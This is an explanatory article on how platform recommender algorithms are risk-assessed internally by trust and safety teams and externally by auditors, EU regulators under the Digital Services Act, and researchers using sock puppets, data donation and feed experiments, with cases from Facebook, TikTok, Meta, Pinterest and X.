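# What external audits can show about platform algorithms when internal safety reviews are hidden

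## Who reviews a platform's algorithms, inside and outside the company

Social networks, video apps and online shops depend on recommender systems, which select and order what each user sees. These systems can spread falsehoods widely, or show an unhappy teenager one video about sadness after another. Large companies therefore employ trust and safety teams, who write a platform's safety rules, measure harm and review product changes. Their work informs internal risk reviews, in which a company assesses the harm that a feature or algorithm may cause and decides what to do about it. Outsiders rarely see these reviews. Auditors, regulators, academics and journalists examine the same algorithms, but they have very unequal access, and what they can conclude depends on it.

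### A ranking change at Facebook

In January 2018 Facebook (now Meta) changed its News Feed ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reconstructed the change from internal documents in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Facebook gave a like 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, fellow group members or strangers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said publicly that the aim was users' well-being, but staff were also worried internally that people were commenting and posting less.

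That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive posts were going viral while items on self-care and animals did poorly. One post about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in blaming the new ranking, but a team of Facebook data scientists cited his complaint in a memo and agreed that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

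Data scientists on Facebook's integrity team, its trust and safety staff, later singled out a component called "downstream MSI". It raised a post in the feed if a model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening this component for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend the change to other content. She told colleagues in April 2020 that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

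Anyone who opened Facebook that summer saw only the resulting feed. The tests, the proposal and Zuckerberg's answer became public in September 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents.

### Four questions about one feed

People who argue about such an episode tend to confuse four questions: what users see, what harm follows, what the company knew, and whether its safeguards work. The evidence for each comes from a different source.

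Outsiders can most easily study what users see. Peretti could infer some of this from BuzzFeed's own traffic, and a researcher can record feeds directly.

Harm is much harder to establish. A political party in Poland told Facebook's researchers that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. This is the party's own account of its conduct, and it does not show how the posts affected voters. In Spain, the firm Constella Intelligence found 43% more insults and threats on public pages about politics over the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of 2017, but the clashes could account for much of that. Facebook argued in a 2021 staff memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before social media and had fallen in several countries where social media use is high. That is a fair reply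 to the charge that Facebook is the main cause of a divided society, but it does not address the narrower complaint of the company's own researchers that the ranking made angry posts spread further.

Records can show what the company knew and when, which measurements of the feed cannot. Stepanov's memo shows that by April 2020 the chief executive had heard the proposal and set a condition.

Testing whether a mitigation (a measure intended to reduce a harm) works requires comparing the feed with and without it. A single figure can mislead. In the same memo, Facebook said hate speech made up about 0.05% of all content views, a measure called prevalence. That figure covers only hate speech, but downstream MSI also boosted posts that were false or inflammatory without being hate speech.

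Companies make the comparison with A/B experiments, which give randomly chosen users a changed version of the product and compare them with other users. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of these experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook's staff asked users which posts were bad for the world, trained a model to predict the answers, and moved such posts down the feed. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits, and the company approved it. A Facebook spokesman told the reporters that the company never makes a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. An outsider who tested the approved version might well have found that it helped,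 but only someone with the earlier results could say how much more the stronger version had reduced objectionable content.

### How a feed is made, and where safety measures enter

A typical recommender system works in four steps. It gathers candidates, perhaps a few thousand posts from friends, groups, followed pages and strangers. It scores them by predicting what the user will do with each one. It filters out posts that break the rules or that the user has already seen. Then it puts the rest in order. Engineers often repeat or rearrange these steps, but the score usually matters most, and in its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

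score = (weight of a like × predicted chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × predicted chance of a comment) + …

Suppose a feed used Facebook's points as weights. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment would score 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A post with a 5% chance of each would score 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55 and rank higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the first post. If quarrels attract comments, such weights can produce a quarrelsome feed without anyone intending it.

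Platforms can add safety measures at any step. Facebook made several temporary "break glass" changes around the US election of November 2020. One, which it kept afterwards, removed political and newly created groups from the candidates for recommendation. Another changed how posts were scored. Roose and colleagues reported that, days after the vote, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret internal rating of news publishers, and CNN and NPR became more visible while highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less so. Such measures have drawbacks. Facebook also limited live videos that its software predicted might be about the election, and admitted that this restricted a good deal of ordinary content, some of it unrelated to the election.

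An undated plan that leaked from the company, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, gives a close view of how staff test measures of this kind. They wanted to reduce inflammatory posts and misinformation in countries at risk of violence, where fact-checkers and automated detection missed a lot. They chose three changes that ignore what a post is about:

- slow down posts that are moving quickly along a chain of reshares;
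- demote posts at least two reshares away from the original;
- remove downstream MSI for all content.

The experiment was to run for a month in most of the countries that Facebook rated most at risk, excluding the United States, with 3% in the test groups and 1% in a control group. Staff would track inflammatory content and misinformation alongside MSI and the number of visits. The company could then learn from one experiment how much a measure reduced harm and how much it reduced engagement.

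### The Digital Services Act in outline

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, makes some of this work compulsory. Its strictest rules apply to services with over 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates these services. Its list of 6 November 2026 has 28, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and, since August, ChatGPT. Article 34 requires each company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks (quoted in Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These are large-scale harms that arise from a service's design, operation or use, such as the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, children or mental health. Article 35 requires the company to mitigate those risks, and Article 37 requires it to commission and pay for a yearly independent audit. Article 40 gives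 regulators and researchers access to data, and Article 42 requires the company to publish reports on its risk assessments and audits. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

### The reviewers

According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, what an audit finds depends on which parts of a system the auditor examines. These parts include the software, staff, incentives and business model. The results also depend on when the audit is done. Reviewers also differ in who appoints them.

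| Reviewer | Who appoints them | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety team | The company | Experiments, user data, ranking changes, and much of the debate over them |
| Statutory auditor | The company, under a legal duty | Internal systems and records needed to check compliance with the DSA |
| Regulator (for the largest platforms, the European Commission) | EU law | Risk reports, and internal information that it demands |
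| Vetted researcher | A national regulator approves them | Non-public data for an approved study of systemic risk |
| Independent researcher or journalist | Nobody | Feeds, public data, data that users donate, and leaks |

Trust and safety staff see the most, but they work for the company whose product they judge. Any outsider could use some of their methods. In July 2019 a Facebook researcher set up a dummy account and engaged with whatever the software suggested. Within days the account received only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content, according to the CBS News article *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*. A journalist could have done the same, but Facebook's researcher had colleagues who could check the result against the records of real users and try out a remedy. Executives decide whether the company adopts the remedy.

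The statutory auditor is external to the company but paid by it. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) states that a valid audit under the DSA requires meaningful access to a company's algorithmic and IT systems, including its testing environments. That is far more access than most academics get. The auditor judges only whether the company complies with its obligations under the DSA.

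Even so, a legal standard improves on the earlier voluntary audits. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors delivered a sharply critical 89-page report. But the audit scope, meaning the systems, period, obligations and questions an audit covers, was limited to the United States, at a time when Facebook's record in other countries was under heavy scrutiny. The auditors also had no predetermined audit criteria, the standards against which an auditor judges compliance. The German Marshall Fund adds that Facebook was not obliged to act on the findings, and the company said it would not make every change the auditors had called for.

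A regulator can challenge a platform's internal risk review. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, that the feed may draw users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) distinguishes two charges, that TikTok failed to assess adequately how its recommender system creates or worsens the risk (Article 34) and that it failed to take effective measures against that risk (Article 35). A company could breach either article without breaching the other. Both findings are preliminary and precede any final decision.

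The timing of a review can matter as much as its quality. The Commission's investigation of the social network X, widened in January 2026, covers the risks of X's switch to a recommender system built on the AI model Grok. At the same time, the Commission opened a separate investigation into Grok's functions within X, including X's duty to send it a risk assessment of those functions before deploying them, EUbusiness reported.

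Vetted researchers apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's non-public data, which they must use to study systemic risks in the EU. Other independent researchers have a right to data that is already public. Companies do not always comply. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for giving researchers inadequate access to data, as The Decoder noted in *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*.

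Without such access, researchers mostly work with black-box access, which lets them see a system's outputs, and perhaps vary its inputs, but not see how it works. They run sock-puppet accounts, which record what the platform shows to a given kind of user, or ask volunteers to donate their data. Panigutti and colleagues searched some 300 studies for methods of auditing algorithms, but they relied on public examples and so had to leave out the work of trust and safety teams. They hoped that the risk assessments published under the DSA would narrow this gap.

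The difficulty remains even when a company cooperates. From September to December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave randomly chosen Facebook users a feed in reverse chronological order and compared them with users of the normal ranked feed. Content from untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, so the algorithm seemed to reduce users' exposure to it. But Facebook made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes during the experiment, which altered the ranked feed used for comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) analyzed a separate set of Facebook data in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* and found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part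 of the original result. The 24% cannot simply be subtracted from the 40.9%, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods do not match exactly.

Guess and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, but platforms keep no public register of changes to their algorithms. The timing and effects of most of the 63 changes remain unknown outside Meta. Although Facebook had said publicly that it was changing its feed, Michael Wagner, the study's independent rapporteur, recalled that the researchers did not discuss this widely, Courthouse News reported. Meta said that it had been forthcoming.

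## How trust and safety teams assess an algorithm's risks before and after launch

Companies normally have internal records of ranking changes that outsiders cannot date or measure. Review procedures differ between companies, which publish little about them, but leaks, company statements and papers by platform engineers give enough detail to reconstruct a typical review. In a hypothetical case, engineers at a video app want to give more weight to predicted watch time, so that videos people are likely to finish move up the feed.

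### From the intake form to the experiment

The product team (the engineers and the manager responsible for the feature) first fills in an intake form describing what will change, whom it will affect, what data it uses and what harm they foresee. At Meta, the team answers a questionnaire about the project, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). The answers shape the rest of the review, so a team that describes the new weight as routine tuning may never be asked about teenagers.

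The next step is risk screening, in which a reviewer or software compares the form with the company's rules and legal duties, then lists the risks and the requirements that the team must meet before launch. For the watch-time change, one requirement might be to measure views of self-harm content separately for minors. Reviewers have more power at some companies than at others. Under Meta's older system, product teams could not release an update to billions of users until risk assessors approved it.

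Staff can list a risk without analysing it. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that TikTok's own risk assessments had named some of the "rabbit hole" problems that, in the Commission's preliminary view, the company failed to assess adequately. In the invented case, an entry such as "may increase repeated exposure to sad videos" would only name the risk. To analyse it, staff would have to find out how many users get long runs of such videos, how old those users are and what ends the runs.

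The engineers then test the new ranking offline by running it on stored data from past sessions and comparing the feeds it would have produced with the feeds people saw. The test report might show that the new weight moves many borderline videos towards the top. Such tests cost little and expose nobody to harm, but the stored data cover only people's reactions to the old feed, so they cannot show how someone would behave after a week with the new one. Ranking engineers usually decide whether the results justify a live test, though a reviewer may have required a particular offline result first.

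The live test is an A/B experiment, and the company keeps a record of its design and results. A careful design fixes in advance who takes part, how long the experiment runs, which safety metrics count and what result would stop it. Otherwise, a product team can pick the most flattering metrics afterwards. Such experiments largely drive product decisions at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, as its engineers describe in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026). Staff judge each version of the ranking or filtering by engagement and by how much of a given kind of content users saw. The product team normally runs the experiment, and trust and safety staff can stop it only if the company has given them that power.

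### How staff estimate prevalence

These experiments usually measure safety by prevalence, the share of all views that go to harmful content, which in practice means content that breaks the platform's rules. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric and said it measured its work internally the same way. YouTube has a similar measure, the "violative view rate", which Google (2024) listed under "Measuring Success" in its DSA risk assessment.

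Platforms count views of posts that break the rules because one such post may reach a million people and another may reach nobody. The count also reflects several kinds of failure. Facebook (2019) explained that people may see harmful content because the company detected it too late, took too long to review it, judged it wrongly or never found it.

No company can check billions of views, so staff draw a sample and label the content in it. If 20 of 10,000 randomly sampled views showed violating content, they would estimate that 0.20% of all views did. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11% to 0.29%, which is far too wide to reveal a rise to 0.23%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an experiment would need roughly 370,000 labelled views in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

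Companies reduce the labour by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. Meta, for example, may sample more views from groups than from the main feed (Meta, *Prevalence*, 2025). *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system at Pinterest, in which an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. To correct for this, the calculation gives an item with ten times the usual chance of selection a tenth of the weight. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not make it systematically too high or too low. Even with such methods, some violations are so rare that Meta can give only an upper limit, such as no more than 4 views in 10,000.

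The labels themselves contain errors. Meta may have two people label each item and a third settle disagreements. Pinterest has moved to a large language model, which labels the sample according to a written policy. Before using it for a policy, staff compare its results with the majority verdict of three human labels. The change made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper, so Pinterest now measures prevalence daily. For rare harms, however, a tiny rate of false alarms can swamp the true figure:

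measured prevalence = (share of violations caught × true prevalence) + (false alarm rate × share of harmless views)

Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views. The measured prevalence is then about 0.19% (0.09% from real violations plus 0.1% from false alarms), nearly double the true figure. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their instructions to the model mainly to avoid false alarms.

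In an A/B experiment, most of this error cancels out when staff subtract one group's figure from the other's, if the false alarm rate is the same in both. A new ranking can make the rates differ. At Pinterest, the false alarms are usually material that comes close to violating the policy. If the watch-time change promoted such borderline videos, the model could raise more false alarms in the test group and exaggerate the increase in violations. Experts would have to check samples from both groups to find out.

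Pinterest's engineers also consider it impractical to have a language model label content for every experiment. They built a cheaper substitute measure, calibrated it on the daily labelled sample without extra labelling, and then compared it with the model's labels in live experiments. Anyone who later reviews an experiment would need to know which method produced the safety figure.

Prevalence misses harm that the rules do not cover. A video about loneliness may not break any rules, so a teenager could watch hundreds of them without increasing prevalence. Meta's figures also leave out private conversations, though they cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views.

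### A launch decision

Suppose that the watch-time experiment produces these results. The figures are illustrative, and chance is an unlikely explanation for either difference.

| Measure | Old ranking | New ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent per user | 100 (index) | 101 | +1% |
| Share of views that are harmful | 0.20% | 0.23% | +0.03 percentage points, or +15% |

If harmful views rise from 20 to 23 in every 10,000, a product manager might correctly call this only 3 more views per 10,000, while a safety analyst might correctly call it a 15% increase. On an app with a billion views a day, harmful views would rise from 2 million to 2.3 million a day, or slightly more if people also watched 1% more videos.

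Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of harm, since 300,000 extra views of videos that encourage suicide are worse than 300,000 extra views of mild nudity. It also depends on who sees them. If the whole increase fell on 1% of users with average viewing habits, the harmful share of their feeds would jump from 0.2% to 3.2%, but the overall average would be the same as if the increase were spread evenly. The extra time lets the company show more advertisements, but it doesn't necessarily benefit users.

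The team should also look for a better compromise. Suppose a smaller increase in the weight raised time spent by 0.8% and harmful views to 0.21%. The company would give up a fifth of the extra time but avoid two-thirds of the extra harmful views, which would make the original version hard to defend.

The trust and safety team writes a recommendation that includes the results, the alternatives and its advice. The product team may write a competing one. A manager or launch committee then decides, though senior executives can overrule them, as Zuckerberg could when Stepanov's team proposed to extend the downstream MSI change. The final record should show who decided, on what conditions, and why they rejected the other options. If it contains only the word "approved", a later reader cannot tell whether the decision-maker saw the alternatives.

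After launch, staff watch whether the harm stays within the expected range. They may keep a small group of users on the old ranking for some months as a comparison. At Pinterest, an alert goes to an employee on call when the weekly prevalence of harmful content shifts by more than a threshold set for each policy, and the charts include a history of launches to help staff find the cause. Staff treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the same sample and had experts check the items that influenced the result most. These checks are sensible because false positives inflate measures of rare harms, but they also delay the response to a genuine rise. User reports can't replace prevalence measurements, since the two correlate only weakly at Pinterest. The product team can usually reverse its own change. If it refuses, trust and safety staff have to take the dispute to someone senior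 enough to order the reversal.

### Meta's Risk Review

Meta's programme grew out of its privacy reviews, which current and former employees trace to a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Reviewers also asked whether a feature could harm minors or worsen the spread of misleading or toxic content. Until 2025, people did almost all of this work.

In May 2025 NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including those for critical updates to its algorithms. A product team would complete a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" from an AI system that listed the risks and the requirements. The team would then verify its own compliance with those requirements. Human review would no longer be the default, though product teams could request it and some projects with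 new kinds of risk would also receive it. Meta was considering automating even its reviews of youth safety, AI safety and "integrity", which covers violent content and falsehoods.

The plan made an exception for the EU, where Meta told staff that its European headquarters in Ireland would still handle decisions and oversight for products and user data. NPR suggested that this could partly shield European users from the change. The exception determines which office is responsible, but would not by itself prevent that office from using the same software.

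Former staff objected mainly to the shift of power towards product teams. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An anonymous former executive expected that launching faster with less scrutiny would create more risk. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable and thought automation could cut duplicated work, as long as people kept a check on it.

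Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and was auditing the results. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further, telling the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that people write rules in advance, software applies them, and a person handles any problem that the software flags or the rules do not cover. For example, he said, the software could apply a set of data-deletion rules to a new product before a final human review.

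Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the two sides disagree less about the procedure than about its weak point, which is that it relies on the system to recognise an unusual project. If the engineers behind the watch-time change did not mention that it might prolong runs of sad videos, the software might not flag the project, and no human reviewer would see it. The old reviewers could also miss things, but their job was to question the team's description.

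Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) make a broader objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group. They argue that AI can only reproduce patterns in its training data, so a system trained on Meta's past approvals would repeat the company's past mistakes. This overstates the limits of current AI, and Sherman describes rules written by people, not a model trained on old decisions. But written rules have a similar limit, because they can cover only the risks their authors have thought of.

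In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100 (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained the cuts by saying that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*).

In March 2026, Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. By Protti's account, AI fills in parts of the intake documents, finds the relevant requirements and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing code. In most cases it does a "first pass", and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti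 also says monitoring continues as products change.

Earlier warnings help because engineers can change a design more easily before they have finished it. But Protti doesn't give an error rate, the number of launches that reviewers stopped or the share of cases that reached a person. Even a low error rate would matter at this scale. If Meta ran a hypothetical 30,000 reviews a year and automated 90% of them, missing a serious risk in 1% of the automated cases would let 270 such projects through a year.

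Meta has published comparisons of this kind for content moderation. When employees told the Guardian that AI moderation was "a mess", the company responded that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content and found 10% more violations (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Deciding whether a post breaks a rule is easier to score than predicting what a new ranking will do, so these figures provide little evidence about Risk Review. A company could still have experts review a random sample of automated decisions and measure how often they disagree.

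### What other platforms disclose

The risk assessments that companies publish under the DSA cover a whole service over a year rather than individual launches. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, compared this year's documents. Snapchat added two risks to its list, access to the app by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime, while Meta said that it had "fully integrated" the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors. Snapchat's additions show that its staff revised the list, but not how they weighed risks when deciding whether to launch something. Snap, the app's owner, said at a meeting in March 2026 that it considers safety and privacy when it looks at new features, according to notes published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU-backed online safety initiative. That statement does not show which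 staff do this or whether they can stop a release.

TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. The number measures how much TikTok labelled. To judge users' exposure, a reader would also need the share of views that went to unlabelled AI-generated videos.

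Pornhub refused to verify the age of all visitors, arguing that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor rejected the argument, but because Pornhub explained its decision, outsiders can see it and contest it. Companies could often disclose much more than they do. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk*, which draws on litigation documents, found that Snap's and YouTube's published EU assessments include very little of their internal measurement.

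### The duty to assess a feature before launch

A yearly assessment can come too late for a feature that suddenly changes a service. Article 34 of the DSA therefore also requires an assessment before a company deploys a function that is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. The law does not define a critical impact, so the company first decides whether a change qualifies. A small adjustment to a ranking weight probably would not, whereas a new recommender system might. The watch-time change falls between these, so whether the law requires an assessment could depend on how the product team filled in the intake form.

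In April 2024 TikTok released TikTok Lite, a slimmed-down app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide the risk assessment required before launch. A company that had already completed one should have been able to hand it over in that time, but TikTok missed the deadline.

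On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings. It suspected that TikTok had launched the programme without first diligently assessing its risks, especially addiction among children, and said it intended to order a suspension. TikTok objected that the rewards were not available to under-18s and that it limited how much daily video watching could earn points. The Commission doubted that TikTok could check ages effectively. A pre-launch assessment would have helped both sides, because it should have contained evidence on how many minors could get past the age check and whether the daily limit reduced compulsive use.

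TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. It committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. In August 2024 the Commission made these commitments binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. The Commission had acted within days over a missing assessment, but it did not decide in this case what an adequate one must contain.

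In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender system could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The investigation of Grok on X, like the earlier TikTok Lite case, partly concerns whether the company assessed the risks before launch, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

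### What records a review should leave

The DSA requires companies to keep the supporting documents of their risk assessments for at least three years, but it does not require a file for each launch. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, offers a more detailed standard. Its framework, SMACTR, is named for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. It borrows from industries such as aerospace, medical devices and finance, where engineers and auditors have long had to document how a product might fail. Under SMACTR, a team inside the company but separate from the product's developers carries out the audit before launch.

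| Stage | Main records | What they could contain for the watch-time change |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | Why the company wants longer viewing, and whom it could harm |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved; interviews; analysis of possible failures | Who built the ranking, and how it could produce long runs of sad videos |
| Artifact collection | Audit checklist; descriptions of the models and data | What the watch-time model predicts, for whom it works badly, and which documents are missing |
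| Testing | Results of attempts to make the system fail; risk chart | Feeds of test accounts that linger on sad videos, with each failure rated by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Plan to fix problems; design history file; summary report | The case for a smaller weight, and the full file behind it |

The design history file, an idea from medical device regulation, gathers the documents from the whole process. A later reader could trace a risk from the first form to the decision and notice if a later document left it out. Under the framework, the company's own managers decide after the audit whether to launch, and staff track whether the product team makes the promised fixes.

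Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an employer with the people they examine. But internal auditors can see training data, unfinished models and design choices that outside auditors seldom get, and can raise problems while the company can still change the product. Their independence depends partly on whether they can reach senior management without going through the product team. The DSA requires some of this separation at the very largest platforms. Under Article 41, they must have a compliance function that is independent of operations, and its head must report directly to the company's management body. That body can still accept a risk against the compliance head's advice.

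A full SMACTR audit would be impractical for each of Meta's tens of thousands of yearly reviews. A company has to save full audits for the changes that matter most and give the rest a shorter check. For changes that get the shorter check, the most useful record may be a brief note, made at the start, of who decided the change was low-risk, what information they had, and whether anyone outside the product team agreed.

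## What outsiders can learn from a platform's outputs and published code

Outsiders cannot read such a note, so they have to start from the feed. If researchers suspect that the hypothetical video app shows teenagers long runs of sad videos, they could create accounts that pose as teenagers, copy public videos, ask real teenagers for their feeds, survey them, or change what some of them see. Each method answers a different question, and none needs the company's consent. The social network X is unusual in that researchers can also read much of its recommender system's code.

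### Sock puppets and scraping

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers invent users with a chosen age, country and pattern of behaviour, program automated browsers to act as those users, and record what the platform recommends. For the video app, they might run 40 accounts with a stated age of 15. Half would linger on sad videos, and the other half would watch every video for the same length of time. If sad videos then made up 30% of the first group's feeds and 5% of the second's, the gap of 25 percentage points would estimate how strongly the system responds to lingering.

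Researchers control everything these accounts do, so they can attribute such a gap to the behaviour they varied. The main error comes from how the accounts imitate real users. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) warn in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, a paper from the German research institute WIK, that scripted accounts do this imperfectly, especially after the first few interactions. An account that lingers on every sad video represents an extreme viewer, and the audit cannot show how many teenagers behave like that. Platforms may also block accounts that look automated, or require a phone number for each account, which makes large samples expensive.

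Scraping begins with a list of pages, search terms or hashtags. A script visits the pages or runs the searches and copies the results, or it requests the data through an API, an interface that the platform provides for other programs. Researchers then label the posts and calculate the share that is harmful. A company's prevalence figure is a share of views rather than posts, so the two are not directly comparable.

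The choice of search terms can distort the result. In a 2025 study of posts that promoted illicit goods on Twitter (now X), Wang and colleagues started with known hashtags, added new ones as they found them, and also checked a random sample of ordinary posts. The hashtags helped them find many kinds of illicit post, but only the random sample could indicate how common such posts were.

Scrapers also miss whatever the platform has already removed. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes samples taken before moderation from samples taken after it, and notes that researchers mostly have to use the second kind. If one platform received 1,000 illegal posts and removed half of them, while another received 10,000 and removed 95%, a scraper would find 500 on each. An API can add biases that outsiders cannot detect, and a platform can withdraw access to it, as X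 did when it ended free access in 2023.

### What users donate and report

Researchers can also ask real users for their data instead of creating fictional users. Volunteers typically install a browser extension that records their feed, which lets researchers estimate what these users see, given their real histories and contacts. The main source of error is self-selection, because people who let strangers record their browsing may differ from people who refuse. Comparisons between volunteers are also hard to interpret. A teenager whose feed is sadder than another's may be older or use the app more, and researchers cannot easily tell which difference the algorithm responded to.

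*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem by comparing two feeds for the same person. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The team's extension captured the first 100 posts under each setting, and a language model classified them. In the algorithmic feed, posts from news organisations were 58% less common and posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were 20% more common, while liberal posts were only 3% more common.

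The researchers could measure what X's ranking promoted without seeing how it worked. But the extension required Chrome on a desktop computer, and only 784 people ran it at the start of the study, about 13% of those who had completed the first survey.

Collecting data through someone's account can also change that person's feed. Harpenau and colleagues report that Juneja and colleagues tried to prevent this in a 2023 study of election misinformation on YouTube. The study's extension ran in the background and deleted the videos it had played from the volunteers' histories, so that YouTube would not recommend more misinformation to them later.

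Researchers need only questions and a sample of users to run a survey. They can estimate how many people say they have seen harmful content and how it affected them, which a recording of a feed does not show. Haimson and colleagues, for example, surveyed users about content moderation in 2021 because they could not get the platforms' moderation logs. However, respondents forget, and may give answers that make them look good. They also cannot observe the algorithm. A teenager can report seeing many sad videos, but not whether the app would have shown fewer to someone who scrolled past the first one.

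### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers have to change a feed to find out how it affects people. They can run a test much like a company's A/B experiment, but with far fewer users because they have to recruit volunteers.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a browser extension that reordered X's algorithmic feed within seconds of a participant opening it. The researchers ran the experiment before the 2024 US election, and *Science* published it in 2025 under a new title. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers targeted posts expressing at least four of them.

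The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it moved these hostile posts down in one group's feeds and added more of them to another group's feeds. Each group had its own control group. Of the 1,256 participants, 727 took part in the experiment that moved posts down and 529 in the one that added them.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
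| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +2.11 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed, on a scale of 0 to 100 | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

The researchers equate the changes in warmth with about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between supporters of the two American parties. But both confidence intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so it is unclear how long the effects lasted. The differences in emotion had already disappeared by then.

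Three quarters of participants, including those in the control groups, said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X. The others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This makes it less likely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also suggests that a survey alone would be a poor way to detect a change in ranking.

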